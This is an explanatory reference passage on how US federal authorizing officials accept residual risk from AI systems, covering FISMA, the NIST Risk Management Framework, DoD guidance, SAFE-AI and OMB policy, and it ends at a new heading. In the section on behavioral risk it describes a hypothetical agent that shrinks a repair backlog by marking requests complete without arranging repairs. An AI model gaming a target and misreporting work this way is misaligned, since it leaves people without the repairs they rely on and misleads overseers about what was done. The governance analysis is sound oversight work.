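# How authorizing officials accept residual risk from AI model behavior

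## How a federal official authorizes a system and accepts its risk

An authorization to operate (ATO) is the signed decision that allows a United States federal information system to run. A senior government official, the authorizing official, signs it after reviewing the system's safeguards and remaining weaknesses, and by signing becomes accountable for the risk. Payroll databases, hospital scheduling systems, logistics networks and public websites all need an ATO. The procedure developed around security and privacy, and the risks it covers are typically those of an intruder stealing records, a virus wiping a disk, or an employee reading a file unrelated to their job.

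Federal agencies now run large AI models inside systems of this kind, and a model can cause harm without an intruder. It may invent a fact, do a task in a way nobody wanted, or help a malicious user. People disagree about whether an official's signature can meaningfully cover such harm. Some hold that the existing procedure already covers it, while others would give the decision to a different official. A third group wants leaders to accept more of the risk so that AI reaches users sooner, and a fourth holds that no one can accept a risk they do not understand.

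### What the law requires

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) gives the head of each agency the first duty to protect its information and systems, including systems that contractors run for the agency. *Federal agency responsibilities*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires this protection to be in proportion to the harm that could follow from "unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification, or destruction". Senior officials must assess the risk to the systems under their control and reduce it cost-effectively "to an acceptable level". The agency must test the controls on every system in its inventory at least once a year and keep a process for fixing deficiencies. It must also tell Congress about a major incident within seven days of having reasonable grounds to think one has occurred.

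An acceptable level of risk implies that someone accepts it, but that section of the statute names no authorizing official. The role comes from the executive branch. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for agencies, requires them in Circular A-130 to follow the Risk Management Framework (RMF). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the government's technical standards, describes the framework and the official's role in it.

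Security specialists sort the harms on FISMA's list by three properties a system should preserve. Confidentiality means only people with permission can read the information. Integrity means that nobody has improperly altered or destroyed it, and that it comes from where it appears to come from. Availability means the people who need it can reach it in time. In a payroll system, a leak of salaries violates confidentiality, tampering with a bank account number violates integrity, and an outage on payday violates availability.

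### The seven steps

NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) divides the work as follows.

1. Prepare. The agency assigns roles, settles how much risk it will tolerate and draws the authorization boundary, the line that marks what belongs to the system.
2. Categorize. The system's owner rates how bad a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would be.
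3. Select. The owner chooses controls, meaning safeguards such as access rules, encryption and audit logs, and tailors them to the system.
4. Implement. Staff put the controls in place and write down how they work.
5. Assess. A control assessor checks whether each control is in place correctly, operates as intended and has the desired effect.
6. Authorize. The authorizing official decides whether the risk is acceptable.
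7. Monitor. The agency keeps testing the controls, records changes to the system and its surroundings, and reports to the official.

After the Prepare step, an agency may take the other steps out of order. A change in the system or in the threats to it can lead the agency to return to an earlier step.

### Scoring a risk

How does an assessor arrive at a statement like "moderate risk"? NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) offers a set of scales, which agencies may adapt. The assessor first scores how likely a harmful event is to begin, then how likely it is to do damage once it has begun. A lookup table turns those two scores into an overall likelihood. The assessor then scores the impact, and a second table combines likelihood and impact into a level of risk. Every scale has the same five rungs, from very low to very high. Arranged by impact, the second table works out as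 follows:

| Impact | Level of risk, as likelihood climbs the five rungs |
|---|---|
| Very low | Very low on every rung |
| Low | Very low on the bottom rung, low on the other four |
| Moderate | Very low on the bottom rung, low on the second, moderate on the top three |
| High | Low on the bottom two rungs, moderate on the middle one, high on the top two |
| Very high | Low on the bottom rung, moderate on the second, high on the middle one, very high on the top two |

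For example, a server might hold personnel records, face the internet and lack the patch for a well-known flaw. The assessor thinks an attack is highly likely and would be highly likely to do damage, so the overall likelihood is high. Theft of the records would seriously harm the agency and its employees, so the impact is also high. The high likelihood and high impact together make the risk high.

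Suppose the patch would break an old program that the personnel office needs until a replacement arrives in six months. Instead of installing it, the owner takes the server off the public internet and lets only a few office machines connect to it. An attack is now unlikely (low), but one that got through would still probably do damage (high). Those two scores combine to a moderate overall likelihood, which together with high impact makes a moderate risk.

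Residual risk is the risk that remains after the agency has applied its safeguards. NIST assumes that some always remains, however the agency responds. Someone has to decide whether the agency can accept that risk for six months.

The tables are less exact than they look. NIST explains in a footnote that "likelihood" here is not a statistical probability but a score that assessors assign from the available evidence, their experience and their judgment. NIST also warns in the guide that risk assessments in general are often imprecise. Anyone applying the second table to AI should notice that the top two levels of likelihood always give the same level of risk. Once an event counts as highly likely, making it more frequent does not raise the risk, and a low-impact event stays a low risk however often it happens.

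### The Authorize step

The first five steps mostly produce documents, and in the sixth a named person makes a decision based on them. NIST defines the authorizing official as someone senior enough in the agency to "formally assume responsibility and accountability" for running the system. Only a government employee may hold the role, because accepting risk for the public is an inherently governmental function. The official usually controls the system's budget or is responsible for the mission it supports, so the person who accepts the risk is often the person who wants the system. NIST reasons that someone in that position has enough standing to understand the risk and to accept it, but a shortage of qualified officials and staff weakens that assumption.

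A designated representative may run the process day to day, collect the paperwork, and negotiate with the system's owner. The official may delegate every duty except explicitly accepting the risk, so the representative may not sign the authorization. Where several organizations share a system, two or more officials may authorize it jointly and record in the system's plans how they have divided the responsibility.

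The step has five tasks. The system's owner assembles the authorization package. The official analyzes it with the agency's senior information security officer and, if the system handles personal information, the agency's senior privacy official. The official then chooses a response to each risk, makes the authorization decision, and reports the decision and any serious weaknesses to more senior officials. Before deciding, the official consults whoever oversees risk for the whole agency, because a weakness in one system can spread to others.

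Four kinds of document make up the package:

- an executive summary, which draws out the main risks
- the security and privacy plans, which describe the controls the system has or will have
- the assessment reports, which record what the assessor found
- the plan of action and milestones, which lists known weaknesses with who will fix each and by when

For the personnel server, the assessment report would record the missing patch, and the plan of action would give the date for replacing the old program. The official can also ask for more, such as a contingency plan or a study of the supply chain. When an outside company provides some of the controls, the agency must make sure the company shares the information the official needs. For a commercial AI model, that company is usually the developer, which knows far more about the model's behavior than the agency does.

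Officials can mitigate a weakness or accept it. The plan of action lists the weaknesses the agency intends to mitigate. Accepted weaknesses stay on record in the assessment report, and the agency watches for changes that would make them worse. Strictly speaking, then, risk acceptance is a recorded decision by someone with the authority to make it, not just a failure to fix a weakness.

People in the field usually describe three outcomes: authorize, authorize with conditions, and deny. NIST does not treat authorization with conditions as a separate decision, because every ATO comes with terms and conditions. The most common condition is an end date. Others limit the number of users, the hours of use or the functions available, or require extra logging. For example, an official might authorize the personnel server for six months and for one office only. An official may also allow a short run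 only to test a system in live conditions before all its controls are in place.

An official denies authorization when the risk is unacceptable and nobody can reduce it immediately. The system then stays off, or if it is already running, all activity on it stops. Officials can also rescind an authorization later if the system's owner breaks its terms.

NIST lists two further decisions. A common control authorization covers safeguards that many systems share, such as the physical security of a data center. An authorization to use lets one agency rely on the package behind another agency's ATO. This practice, called reciprocity, avoids much duplicated work. The first agency's official has already accepted the risk of the service itself, but the second agency's official must still review the package and accept the risk of putting their own agency's information into the service. Many agencies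 obtain commercial cloud services this way, and large AI models generally come as cloud services.

According to NIST, the official accepts risk to the agency's operations (including its mission, image and reputation), the agency's assets, individuals, other organizations and the Nation. In the example, the employees whose records are on the server would bear much of the harm from a theft, but nobody asks them whether they accept the risk. Unlike a patient accepting the risk of an operation, the official accepts this risk by taking responsibility for it on the employees' behalf.

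After signing, the official must keep checking that the owner follows the conditions and judge whether any significant change to the system requires a new authorization. If monitoring is good enough, the agency can remove the authorization's end date and move to ongoing authorization, in which the official reviews the evidence at set intervals and confirms each time that the risk is still acceptable.

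### Civilian, defense and intelligence agencies

All three communities helped write the NIST framework, but they apply it under different authorities. The head of a civilian agency is responsible for security under FISMA and works through the chief information officer, while OMB sets policy and the Department of Homeland Security issues binding directives. NIST's standards do not automatically apply to national security systems, which are federal systems used for intelligence, military or similar functions. The U.S. Code's *National security systems* gives the head of an agency that runs such a system a separate duty to protect it, and an interagency Committee on National Security Systems writes the common rules, including a different method for the Categorize step. The Defense Department applies the RMF through its own instructions, has added guidance on authorizing AI, and lets the military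 services and defense agencies appoint their own authorizing officials. Intelligence agencies do the same under policy from the Director of National Intelligence. An inspector general or external auditor normally evaluates an agency's security program each year, but under the U.S. Code (2023) only an entity chosen by the agency head may evaluate the part that concerns national security systems.

### Three kinds of behavioral risk

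Behavioral risk is the risk of harm from what a model says or does, even when no one has broken into the system. It comes in three kinds, some more familiar to authorizing officials than others.

Model error is a wrong or invented output, or a failed action, from a model that is attempting the task it was given. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) described defense officials using GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal, to produce reports for Congress. If the model invented a spending figure in such a report and a hurried staff officer left it in, Congress would receive a false number even though no outsider had got in, the department's records were intact and the portal was running normally.

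NIST's scales cover accidents and errors, but the highest likelihood level applies to anything that occurs more than 100 times a year. Fortune (2026) reported that GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users. If each of them received one wrong answer in a year, the total would be 17,000 times that threshold, and a model that erred a thousand times less often would get the same likelihood rating.

A model is misaligned when it pursues goals or uses methods that its developers or users did not intend. Suppose a maintenance unit uses an AI agent, a model that can act through other software, to clear a backlog of overdue repair requests. The agent shrinks the backlog by marking requests as complete without arranging any repairs. Because it had permission to close requests, an assessor who checked its access rights would find nothing wrong.

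Misuse occurs when a person uses a working model for a harmful or forbidden purpose. For example, an analyst with a valid account might ask a model to compile everything in the agency's records about a former spouse. This is the most familiar of the three, since FISMA already covers unauthorized use and agencies have long dealt with prying insiders. The main change is that one person can find more information in the same amount of time with a model.

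The framework already covers some such harms, although its language is mostly about intruders. NIST describes information security as protection against unauthorized behavior by a system, but it also says that some privacy risks come from authorized activity. Its example is encryption, which keeps strangers from reading personal data but doesn't prevent the embarrassment a person may suffer when people with permission read it. Agencies therefore need privacy controls as well as security controls. So authorizing officials already accept one class of risk from systems that work exactly as permitted. However, OMB had to write that class into policy, and it covers only personal information. It would not include a false figure in a budget report or a repair that never happened.

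### Frontier models on government networks, as of September 2026

The fullest public account of government use of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, concerns the Defense Department. The department opened GenAI.mil in December 2025 to its workforce of about three million, with Google's Gemini as the only model. Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that the department had cleared that version of Gemini for Impact Level 5. This is the department's highest grade for cloud services that handle sensitive but unclassified information.

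The models behind the portal change over time. Salcedo (2026) reported in *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* that the department said in April 2026 it was adding Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.0 Flash. NIST leaves it to the authorizing official to decide whether each such addition is significant enough to need a new authorization.

OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced ChatGPT as the platform's second model on February 9. Users got it on August 31, after what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) called months of security testing. SpaceX's Grok arrived the same day. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that both have cleared Impact Level 5. Use of GenAI.mil has grown quickly. Hale reported 1.5 million users in June, and Fortune reported about 1.7 million at the start of September.

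The department handled classified networks separately. On May 1, 2026, it announced agreements to deploy AI at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which cover classified information. Washington Technology's *Pentagon makes agreements with 8 companies to add AI to classified networks* (2026) listed the companies as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Oracle joined hours after the first announcement, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). In a statement quoted by DW, the department described the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use". An official still has to authorize the system in which each model runs, because these agreements are not ATOs. In her July *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren criticized the department for releasing "no meaningful information" about contract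 terms that would prevent misuse.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is missing from the May list because it disagreed with the department over what counts as misuse. By Vincent's account, the company insisted on contract terms that would bar mass surveillance of Americans and use in connection with lethal autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use the models for any purpose its leaders considered lawful. Early in 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove the company's products from all national security systems. Anthropic sued, and in late August a federal district judge ruled the designation and the related actions "illegal and baseless", but the removal continued. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on September 11 that the department expected to finish moving its classified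 work to other models within weeks.

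## The view that existing authorization can cover model behavior

An authorizing official reads a statement of what could still go wrong with a system, weighs it against what the agency would lose by going without the system, and decides whether to authorize it. The official has never had to certify that the system is safe, and the harm does not have to come from an intruder. The list of remaining risks can therefore include a missing security patch, a false figure in a report to Congress, or a repair request that an AI agent closed without a repair. Errors like the last two can be listed only if someone has tested for them and recorded how often they happen, who would notice and what harm they would do. On this view, authorization packages for AI systems need better evidence, but the same official can accept the risk in the same way.

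OMB has already extended the framework once, by telling agencies to manage the harm that permitted uses of personal data can do. NIST expects its catalog of security controls to extend to AI systems too. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, agencies can use the catalog to manage risk to AI systems with "methods similar to those required for any type of software". That wording is a little too narrow to fully support the view, because it covers risk *to* AI systems, and an official worried about behavior has to manage risk *from* them.

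*Stewards of Mission Risk* (Stempfley, Letteer and Sienkiewicz, 2026) describes the authorizing official's job broadly enough to cover both attacks and model errors. It calls the official "a mission-risk executive" and objects to the view that the official is "simply a bureaucratic signature". Letteer was an authorizing official for the Marine Corps, and Stempfley and Sienkiewicz were chief information officers of the Defense Information Systems Agency. If the official answers for risk to the mission, it matters little whether a commander acts on a false summary because a hacker altered it or because the model got it wrong. The formal definition of the role is about as broad, although the core knowledge listed in public.cyber.mil's *Authorizing Official/Designated Representative* starts with computer networking and security architecture.

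### How the Defense Department handles a model

The Defense Department (DoD) has turned this approach into a procedure. Its *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) divides an AI system into an infrastructure layer and a model. The infrastructure layer hosts the model and includes servers or a cloud service, storage, network connections and security monitoring. This layer goes through the seven steps and needs an ATO. The model, which DoD describes as an algorithm and a data set, does not, because DoD treats it as one component inside the system's authorization boundary. The guide applies the same split to office servers, cloud services, weapons and small devices in the field, although weapons must also satisfy a separate directive on autonomy. This is guidance on how to meet binding policy, so the military services may meet it differently, and each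 organization sets its own tolerance for risk.

The model goes through DoD's Assess and Incorporate process, a form of the Assess Only route, instead of receiving an ATO. The team works out which security requirements apply, tailors the controls and checks the model against them. It also confirms that nobody has tampered with the model, reviews the code, looks into the suppliers and obtains a software bill of materials (a list of the software's components). After fixing what it finds, the team tests whether the model performs "within accepted parameters". DoD then tells the data scientists and the cybersecurity team to put the model's TEVV results into the system's authorization package, and the whole view depends on this step. Those results can include a measured rate of invented figures or a count of how often an agent closed a request it should have left open. A control assessor reviews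 the combined package, and the authorizing official makes the decision.

If a scan finds a high or critical weakness that nobody can fix before deployment, DoD lets the official either refuse to authorize the system or justify deploying it anyway. The justification goes into the plan of action and milestones and must note the potential risks of using the system "with residual risks that cannot be remediated". (This differs slightly from NIST's practice, which would keep an accepted weakness in the assessment report.) DoD wrote this passage about scans of the infrastructure and the application software, and does not itself extend it to model behavior, though the extension seems natural because a tendency to invent facts is a clear case of a weakness without a complete remedy.

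Under DoD's default, adding a model to an approved system will "typically not require a new system authorization". The team runs the Assess Only checks on the new model and adds its source, training background, scan results and test results to the authorization package. The authorizing official ultimately decides whether a new authorization decision is necessary, and a change in the system's risk should lead to one. This default saves months for a portal like GenAI.mil, which gained two newer Gemini models in April 2026. It also depends heavily on the checks, because a new model can pass every security scan and still behave quite differently from the old one. Unless the team tests for the difference, nobody will know to ask the official for a new decision.

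DoD also argues that an official can accept such risks because transparency in how a model was developed and trained produces evidence that lets the official understand the system's "capabilities, risks, and hardening mitigations taken". In the same chapter, it concedes that there is "no one-size-fits-all answer" to how much cybersecurity evidence is sufficient. Developers are to work out with the official what they must show at each checkpoint, and the result should support the official's "reasonable acceptance" of the remaining risk.

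A defender of the procedure can accept that concession. Nobody expects a hospital scheduling system and a targeting system to meet the same standard, and authorizing officials have always had to set the standard themselves. The drawback is that two officials could both follow the guide and accept the same model for the same job on very different evidence.

The argument from transparency is harder to defend for the models that agencies now buy. In *SAFE-AI*, a report from the nonprofit MITRE, Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) write that developers train commercial language models on "huge, ill-defined data sets" and that vendors do not describe the contents well. "Models are essentially opaque," they add. An official who relies on a vendor's account of training may therefore learn little. Officials can test what the model does without access to the training data, so the case for relying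 on the existing authorization is stronger if it rests on such tests.

### What SAFE-AI and NIST's overlays add

SAFE-AI is meant to help assessors who know the RMF well and AI less well. Kressel and colleagues divide a system into four elements: the environment it runs in, the AI platform, the model and the data. They take their threats from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of techniques for attacking AI systems. For each threat, they describe the concern, list the relevant NIST controls under each element, and state what risk would remain with those controls in place. They identify 100 controls that AI affects and supply questions for the assessor to ask the system's owner. They note that when an outside company supplies the model, it usually shares responsibility for a control with the agency, and somebody has to establish who does which part.

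An authorizing official would find Kressel and colleagues' statements of remaining risk the most useful part of their work, because the official can accept or reject each one as written. For example, a model may repeat sensitive details it memorized in training. Controls reduce this risk, but it is hard to find every path by which the details could leak from a complicated system, so the agency has to keep watching for leaks the controls miss. Kressel and colleagues also write that none of the controls they list can rule out undiscovered flaws.

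The proposal would change three of the seven steps in the Risk Management Framework. In Prepare, agencies would bring in AI specialists and reconsider how much AI risk they can tolerate. Select and Assess would cover the new threats and questions. Authorize would stay the same, which fits the view that the official needs a better authorization package rather than a different job.

However, SAFE-AI is a security document with a narrow scope. Kressel and colleagues leave out reliability, along with fairness and explainability, as "not directly related to the security of AI-enabled systems". They reproduce NIST's list of twelve generative AI risks, which includes confidently stated falsehoods, and note briefly that accidents can do as much harm as attacks. But their tables are organized around attacks. ATLAS lists even hallucination as an opportunity for an adversary, who can find a name that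 a model tends to invent and publish something malicious under it.

NIST is working on its own additions, called control overlays. Each overlay adapts the general catalog of controls to one kind of technology, with notes on how each control applies. The five overlays will cover generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. NIST first aimed to publish a draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, but in January 2026 it issued an annotated outline for predictive AI instead. In that outline, NIST (2026) planned the first full drafts for the third quarter of the fiscal year and the finished series for 2027, if resources allow. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project took that name on October 20, 2026, after an executive order told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place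 of "Artificial Intelligence". The January outline was still the newest document available at that time.

An official deciding about a chatbot today therefore gets no help from the overlays. The outline covers systems that predict machine failures or screen job applicants. The volume on generative AI is next, and the one on agents is last.

It is not yet clear how much the finished overlays will address model behavior. NIST builds them by matching a taxonomy of attacks to its controls, identifying which controls a moderate-impact system should already have, and tailoring the selected controls to each use. The stated aim is to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. Some candidate controls for the predictive overlay could still catch bad behavior, including output filtering, fail-safe procedures and quality metrics for developers. NIST has also asked reviewers whether the catalog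 lacks controls that AI needs, so it has not ruled out adding some.

### Claims, evidence and monitoring

Staff of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, MITRE and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory take a different approach in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025). They start with a claim about the system instead of a list of controls. The top-level claim is always that, within its defined scope and throughout its life, the system will serve its purpose "without introducing unacceptable risks". The developers break this into smaller claims and decide in advance what evidence would support each one and how reviewers will accept or reject it. They then test, fix and retest until the reviewers accept the whole argument, which the paper calls an assurance case.

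For the assistant that drafts reports to Congress, the smaller claims might be that its figures match the source documents, that a reader can trace each figure, and that staff notice when one is wrong. A list of access controls has no obvious place for these claims. In an assurance case, each would need its own evidence, and the official would easily see if there were none that staff notice errors. The assurance case would also cover misuse, because Kapusta and colleagues have developers document foreseeable misuse as part of the system's scope.

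Putting all the evidence into one argument is also meant to expose gaps between reviews that run in parallel. In one of the framework's scenarios, a penetration-testing team checks a robot's software for familiar flaws and a safety board checks its mechanical parts. Both are satisfied, but neither has checked whether doctored input could make the robot move dangerously. The framework describes what a good argument looks like, but it assigns no roles and sets no acceptable level of risk, so the official must still decide whether an argument is good enough. Its designers say it needs more detail before programs can use it.

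The evidence behind an authorization also becomes outdated. Stempfley, Letteer and Sienkiewicz (2026) write in *The Federal System Owner in the Age of Continuous Authorization* that the old cycle "no longer reflects reality". In that cycle, agencies authorized a system, ran it and reassessed it on a schedule, assuming that confidence would last in between. The alternative is continuous authorization. Carroll (2026), in *Outpaced*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, traces the Defense Department's version to Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit. In 2018 Kessel Run won approval for its process of building and testing software, so each update no longer needed separate approval. A team still needs an ordinary ATO before it can qualify under the department's 2024 criteria. It must also monitor its controls continuously, defend the system actively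 and build security testing into development.

Most of what such a team would watch is conventional: control status, software versions, component lists, and scan results. For AI, DoD also wants monitoring to detect "deviations from expected, trained behavior." It expects others to set performance thresholds and decide how often to check them, and it has not yet defined what an AI system must do to earn continuous authorization. Kapusta and colleagues offer a usable list of what to monitor: the algorithm's performance, shifts in the incoming data, signs of mishaps, and operator complaints. They would reassess the system at regular intervals, after any major change, and whenever someone identifies an unanticipated risk.

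If agencies did all this, continuous authorization would suit AI models better than it suits most software. But although continuous monitoring has been a formal requirement since 2014, Carroll finds that agencies rarely achieve it, so officials fall back on ATOs of one to three years and reassess when those expire. In September 2025 the department announced a new construct that relies heavily on automated monitoring, but Carroll considers it too recent to judge. DoD's guide even lets an official accept the risk of not monitoring an AI system at all, with a written justification and an exception to policy.

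### An illustrative risk-acceptance entry

The entry below illustrates what an official would sign, and all its figures are invented. A logistics office wants an assistant that summarizes contractors' inspection reports so that staff can decide faster which invoices to pay and which repairs to order.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Stated failure | A summary omits or misstates something that would change the reader's decision. In a test on 500 past reports, 10 summaries (2 percent) had such a flaw. |
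| Safeguards | Each summary links to the passages behind it. Staff must open the report before approving a payment or a repair. The assistant cannot approve, send or edit anything. In the test, staff caught 8 of the 10 flawed summaries. |
| Residual risk | At 1,000 summaries a month, about 20 will have a flaw and about 4 will get past staff. The usual result is a wrong payment or a late repair, which the office can put right. Impact: moderate. Risk: moderate. |
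| Conditions | One office only. Unclassified reports only. No use for equipment whose failure could injure someone. |
| Monitoring trigger | Each month an employee compares 100 randomly chosen summaries with the reports. Six or more flawed summaries suspend the assistant until the official has reviewed it. A new model version must repeat the 500-report test before anyone uses it. |
| Expiry | Twelve months after signature, or when the developer retires the tested version, whichever comes first. |

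An official could read this in two minutes and refuse it for a good reason. It specifies the failure, who bears it and when the office must stop. The condition about equipment matters most because it excludes cases in which a missed sentence could hurt somebody. Without that condition, a moderate impact rating would be hard to defend.

Both rates are uncertain. Ten flaws in 500 summaries are consistent with a true rate of about 1 to 4 percent. The finding that staff catch 80 percent of flaws rests on only ten cases, and the real figure could be as low as half. If both rates are at the pessimistic end, about 18 flawed summaries a month would get through instead of 4. Both figures fall in the top two likelihood levels on NIST's scales, and either level combined with a moderate impact gives a moderate risk. The entry therefore has to give the official the numbers and their uncertainty. An official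 who saw only the word "moderate" could unknowingly accept a risk more than four times as large as the estimate.

The trigger can also miss a moderate rise in the flaw rate. If the rate stays at 2 percent, chance alone will produce six bad summaries, and so a false alarm, in about one check out of 65. If the rate jumps to 8 percent, the check will catch it about four times in five. But if the rate doubles to 4 percent, the check will miss it about four times in five, and the office might run for months with twice the errors that the official accepted. Checking more summaries each month would help, but it would take more staff time, which somebody would have to approve.

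Entries of the same form could handle the other kinds of behavioral risk, but only for failures that someone has thought of and can describe. For the agent that closes repair requests, the failure would be a request closed without a repair, and one safeguard would be to have a mechanic inspect a sample of the closed requests. For the analyst who looks up a former spouse, DoD's list of controls for AI models already includes monitoring accounts for atypical use.

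### The objection that the tables list attacks

The threats and controls listed in the appendix to DoD's guide may seem to have little to do with model behavior. The appendix lists 31 threats, drawn largely from ATLAS. Nearly all are attacks or steps in an attack, such as poisoning the training data, stealing the model, or flooding it with junk input. The few exceptions include faulty configuration and training that continues after deployment. The list doesn't include wrong answers from a model in good order or an agent that meets its target by cheating.

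DoD calls the appendix a "reasonable starting point", and elsewhere the guide names bias, drift and gradual degradation among the threats to a model in use. But teams with a deadline work from tables, and a team that followed these faithfully would document access to the model in detail and say little about its behavior. SAFE-AI and NIST's overlays draw on similar catalogs of attacks, so adding them would mostly produce more documentation about access. DoD leaves expectations about performance to a separate Responsible AI Toolkit and tells authorizing officials that they are not responsible for it, although they should take the measurements into account.

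On this view, the tables do not limit the official's decision. Under NIST's framework, SP 800-37, the official judges whether a risk is acceptable and does not need proof that nothing will go wrong. NIST's likelihood scores depend partly on the assessor's experience even when the threat is an ordinary hacker. Kapusta and colleagues argue similarly that no one can show an AI system to be "entirely risk-free", so the question is whether the known remaining risks, together with the uncertainty about them, are within what the organization can tolerate. The official may ask for any further evidence that would help, including tests of the model's behavior.

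Model behavior can be easier to measure than the risk of attack. An office can run its assistant on 500 old reports and count the mistakes, but it can't run repeated trials of a foreign intelligence service trying to break in. Officials have accepted the risk of attack for years on much less data, so it would be odd to insist on certainty only for model behavior. How well a test predicts what a model does in real use is a separate problem, and a serious one for agents.

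This answers the demand for certainty, but an official who receives only scan results and access logs is still guessing about the model's behavior, however sound the official's judgment. Carroll also doubts that the people who prepare these packages can fill the gap, because assessing a model takes very different skills from completing RMF paperwork. The existing authorization can cover the summarizing assistant because someone identified how it fails, measured that failure and set a threshold for stopping its use. DoD's procedure allows such an entry but doesn't require one, so an official could authorize the same assistant without it and still follow the guide.

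## The view that a different official should accept behavioral risk

DoD has the authorizing official review a model's test results and says the performance figures "should inform risk decisions," but it also says authorizing officials "are not responsible for model performance." If the authorizing official isn't responsible for a model's wrong answers, someone else has to be, and on this view that person should accept the risk. The authorizing official would still accept the risk of break-ins, leaks and outages.

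The main argument for dividing the decision is that behavioral risk takes different knowledge to judge. An official trained in networks can judge whether a server is too exposed, but whether a 2 percent error rate in maintenance summaries is tolerable depends on what the errors lead to. The head of maintenance knows which late repairs are a nuisance and which ground an aircraft, and also wants the summaries and has to deal with the consequences of their errors.

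DoD does not apply this division consistently. In the same chapter, it writes that the authorizing official will keep assessing and authorizing "mission risk" for as long as the authorization lasts. A commander who acts on a model's false report endangers the mission, so DoD's wording makes the official both responsible and not responsible for that report. DoD also describes the choice of when a model should stop learning as an operational risk decision. It includes the organization that will use an AI system in the system's governance, but gives that organization no document to sign.

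### Whether a false answer is a loss of integrity

Part of the dispute depends on how a loss of integrity is defined. In the Categorize step, agencies rate their systems under Federal Information Processing Standard 199 (FIPS 199), which NIST published in 2004. FIPS 199 defines a loss of integrity as "the unauthorized modification or destruction of information." A model that nobody has tampered with could confidently tell a budget officer that a program cost $40 million when the ledger has the correct figure, $14 million.

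On a narrow reading, no integrity has been lost, because the model had permission to answer and the ledger is intact. The false figure is then a performance problem, and someone other than the authorizing official should deal with it.

A broader reading is based on the word "improper" in the statutory definition of integrity, which FIPS 199 repeats. A change can be improper even if the account that made it had permission. Suppose the model is an agent with write access and changes a correct ledger entry from $14 million to $40 million. The record is now wrong, and an auditor would hardly care that the agent's credentials were valid.

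The broader reading fits the ledger well but fits the answer on the budget officer's screen poorly, because there the model made a new false statement and modified nothing. President Trump's June 2026 directive on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, also fits the narrow reading better. It orders tests to assure the "confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability, and interoperability" of AI systems. If integrity already included correct answers, there would be little reason to list reliability separately.

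The definition of integrity matters less than it might seem. The integrity checks that DoD recommends for models can confirm that nobody has changed the model's files, but an unchanged model can still answer $40 million. Calling that answer a loss of integrity would add it to the risks the authorizing official has to consider, but wouldn't give the official a way to detect it. Under the narrow definition, the official would still be responsible for the risk, because NIST has authorizing officials accept risk to the agency's operations as a whole, including its mission.

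### High-impact AI in civilian agencies

Civilian agencies already divide the decision to accept risk for their most consequential uses of AI. Vought (2025) writes in a footnote to OMB memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, that accepting risk for an AI use case is "separate from, and does not supersede" the authorization of the system. For a high-impact use, the agency therefore needs a second signature, from someone who accepts the risk of using the AI for that purpose.

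AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights, health, safety or access to government services, among other things. OMB presumes that certain uses qualify, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, screening job applicants and detecting benefit fraud. An official who thinks a listed use is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the chief AI officer, the senior official who oversees the agency's use of AI.

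A benefits agency might want to use a model to flag suspicious claims, and then suspend payment on those claims. Staff first test the model under realistic conditions. If the vendor won't share the model or its data, staff can still send sample claims to the model and study the results. They then write an impact assessment covering the expected benefit, the quality of the data, the effects on people's privacy and civil rights, the costs, and the schedule for reassessment. A reviewer within the agency who did not help develop the AI looks for gaps. The person who will accept the risk receives the reviewer's comments and signs the assessment.

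Vought requires agencies to let "trained and accountable agency officials at the lowest appropriate level" accept AI risk, but does not specify their rank. OMB encourages agencies to choose people accountable for the mission's outcome. For the fraud model, that would probably be the head of the benefits program, while the authorizing official signs for the computers. An agency can give both jobs to one person, and since NIST expects authorizing officials to be responsible for the mission or the budget, the same person may hold both at some agencies.

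The chief AI officer runs this process but does not normally accept the risk. The officer's main power is to waive required practices after finding in writing that a practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer may not delegate that power, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver and its justification. A small, short pilot can proceed without all the required practices if the chief AI officer certifies it.

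The risks in M-25-21 are close to what this reference calls behavioral risk. They include misleading outputs, outputs that make it easier for people to do deliberate harm, the use of a model for a task it is bad at, and cases in which an AI application silently declines to act. OMB leaves out the security and privacy of the data that goes into a model, which the ATO process already handles. People affected by a decision must also have a chance to appeal to a human when appropriate, whereas an ATO provides nothing similar for the employees whose records are on the personnel server.

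The signature is mandatory only for high-impact uses. An assistant that drafts a report to Congress may produce a false spending figure without being the principal basis for a decision about rights or safety. An agency can also argue that a model's output is only one of several things its staff consider. In either case, the agency could run the model with an ATO without anyone signing to accept its errors. OMB also excludes AI components of national security systems and exempts the intelligence agencies from the high-impact practices.

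### National security systems before and after NSPM-11

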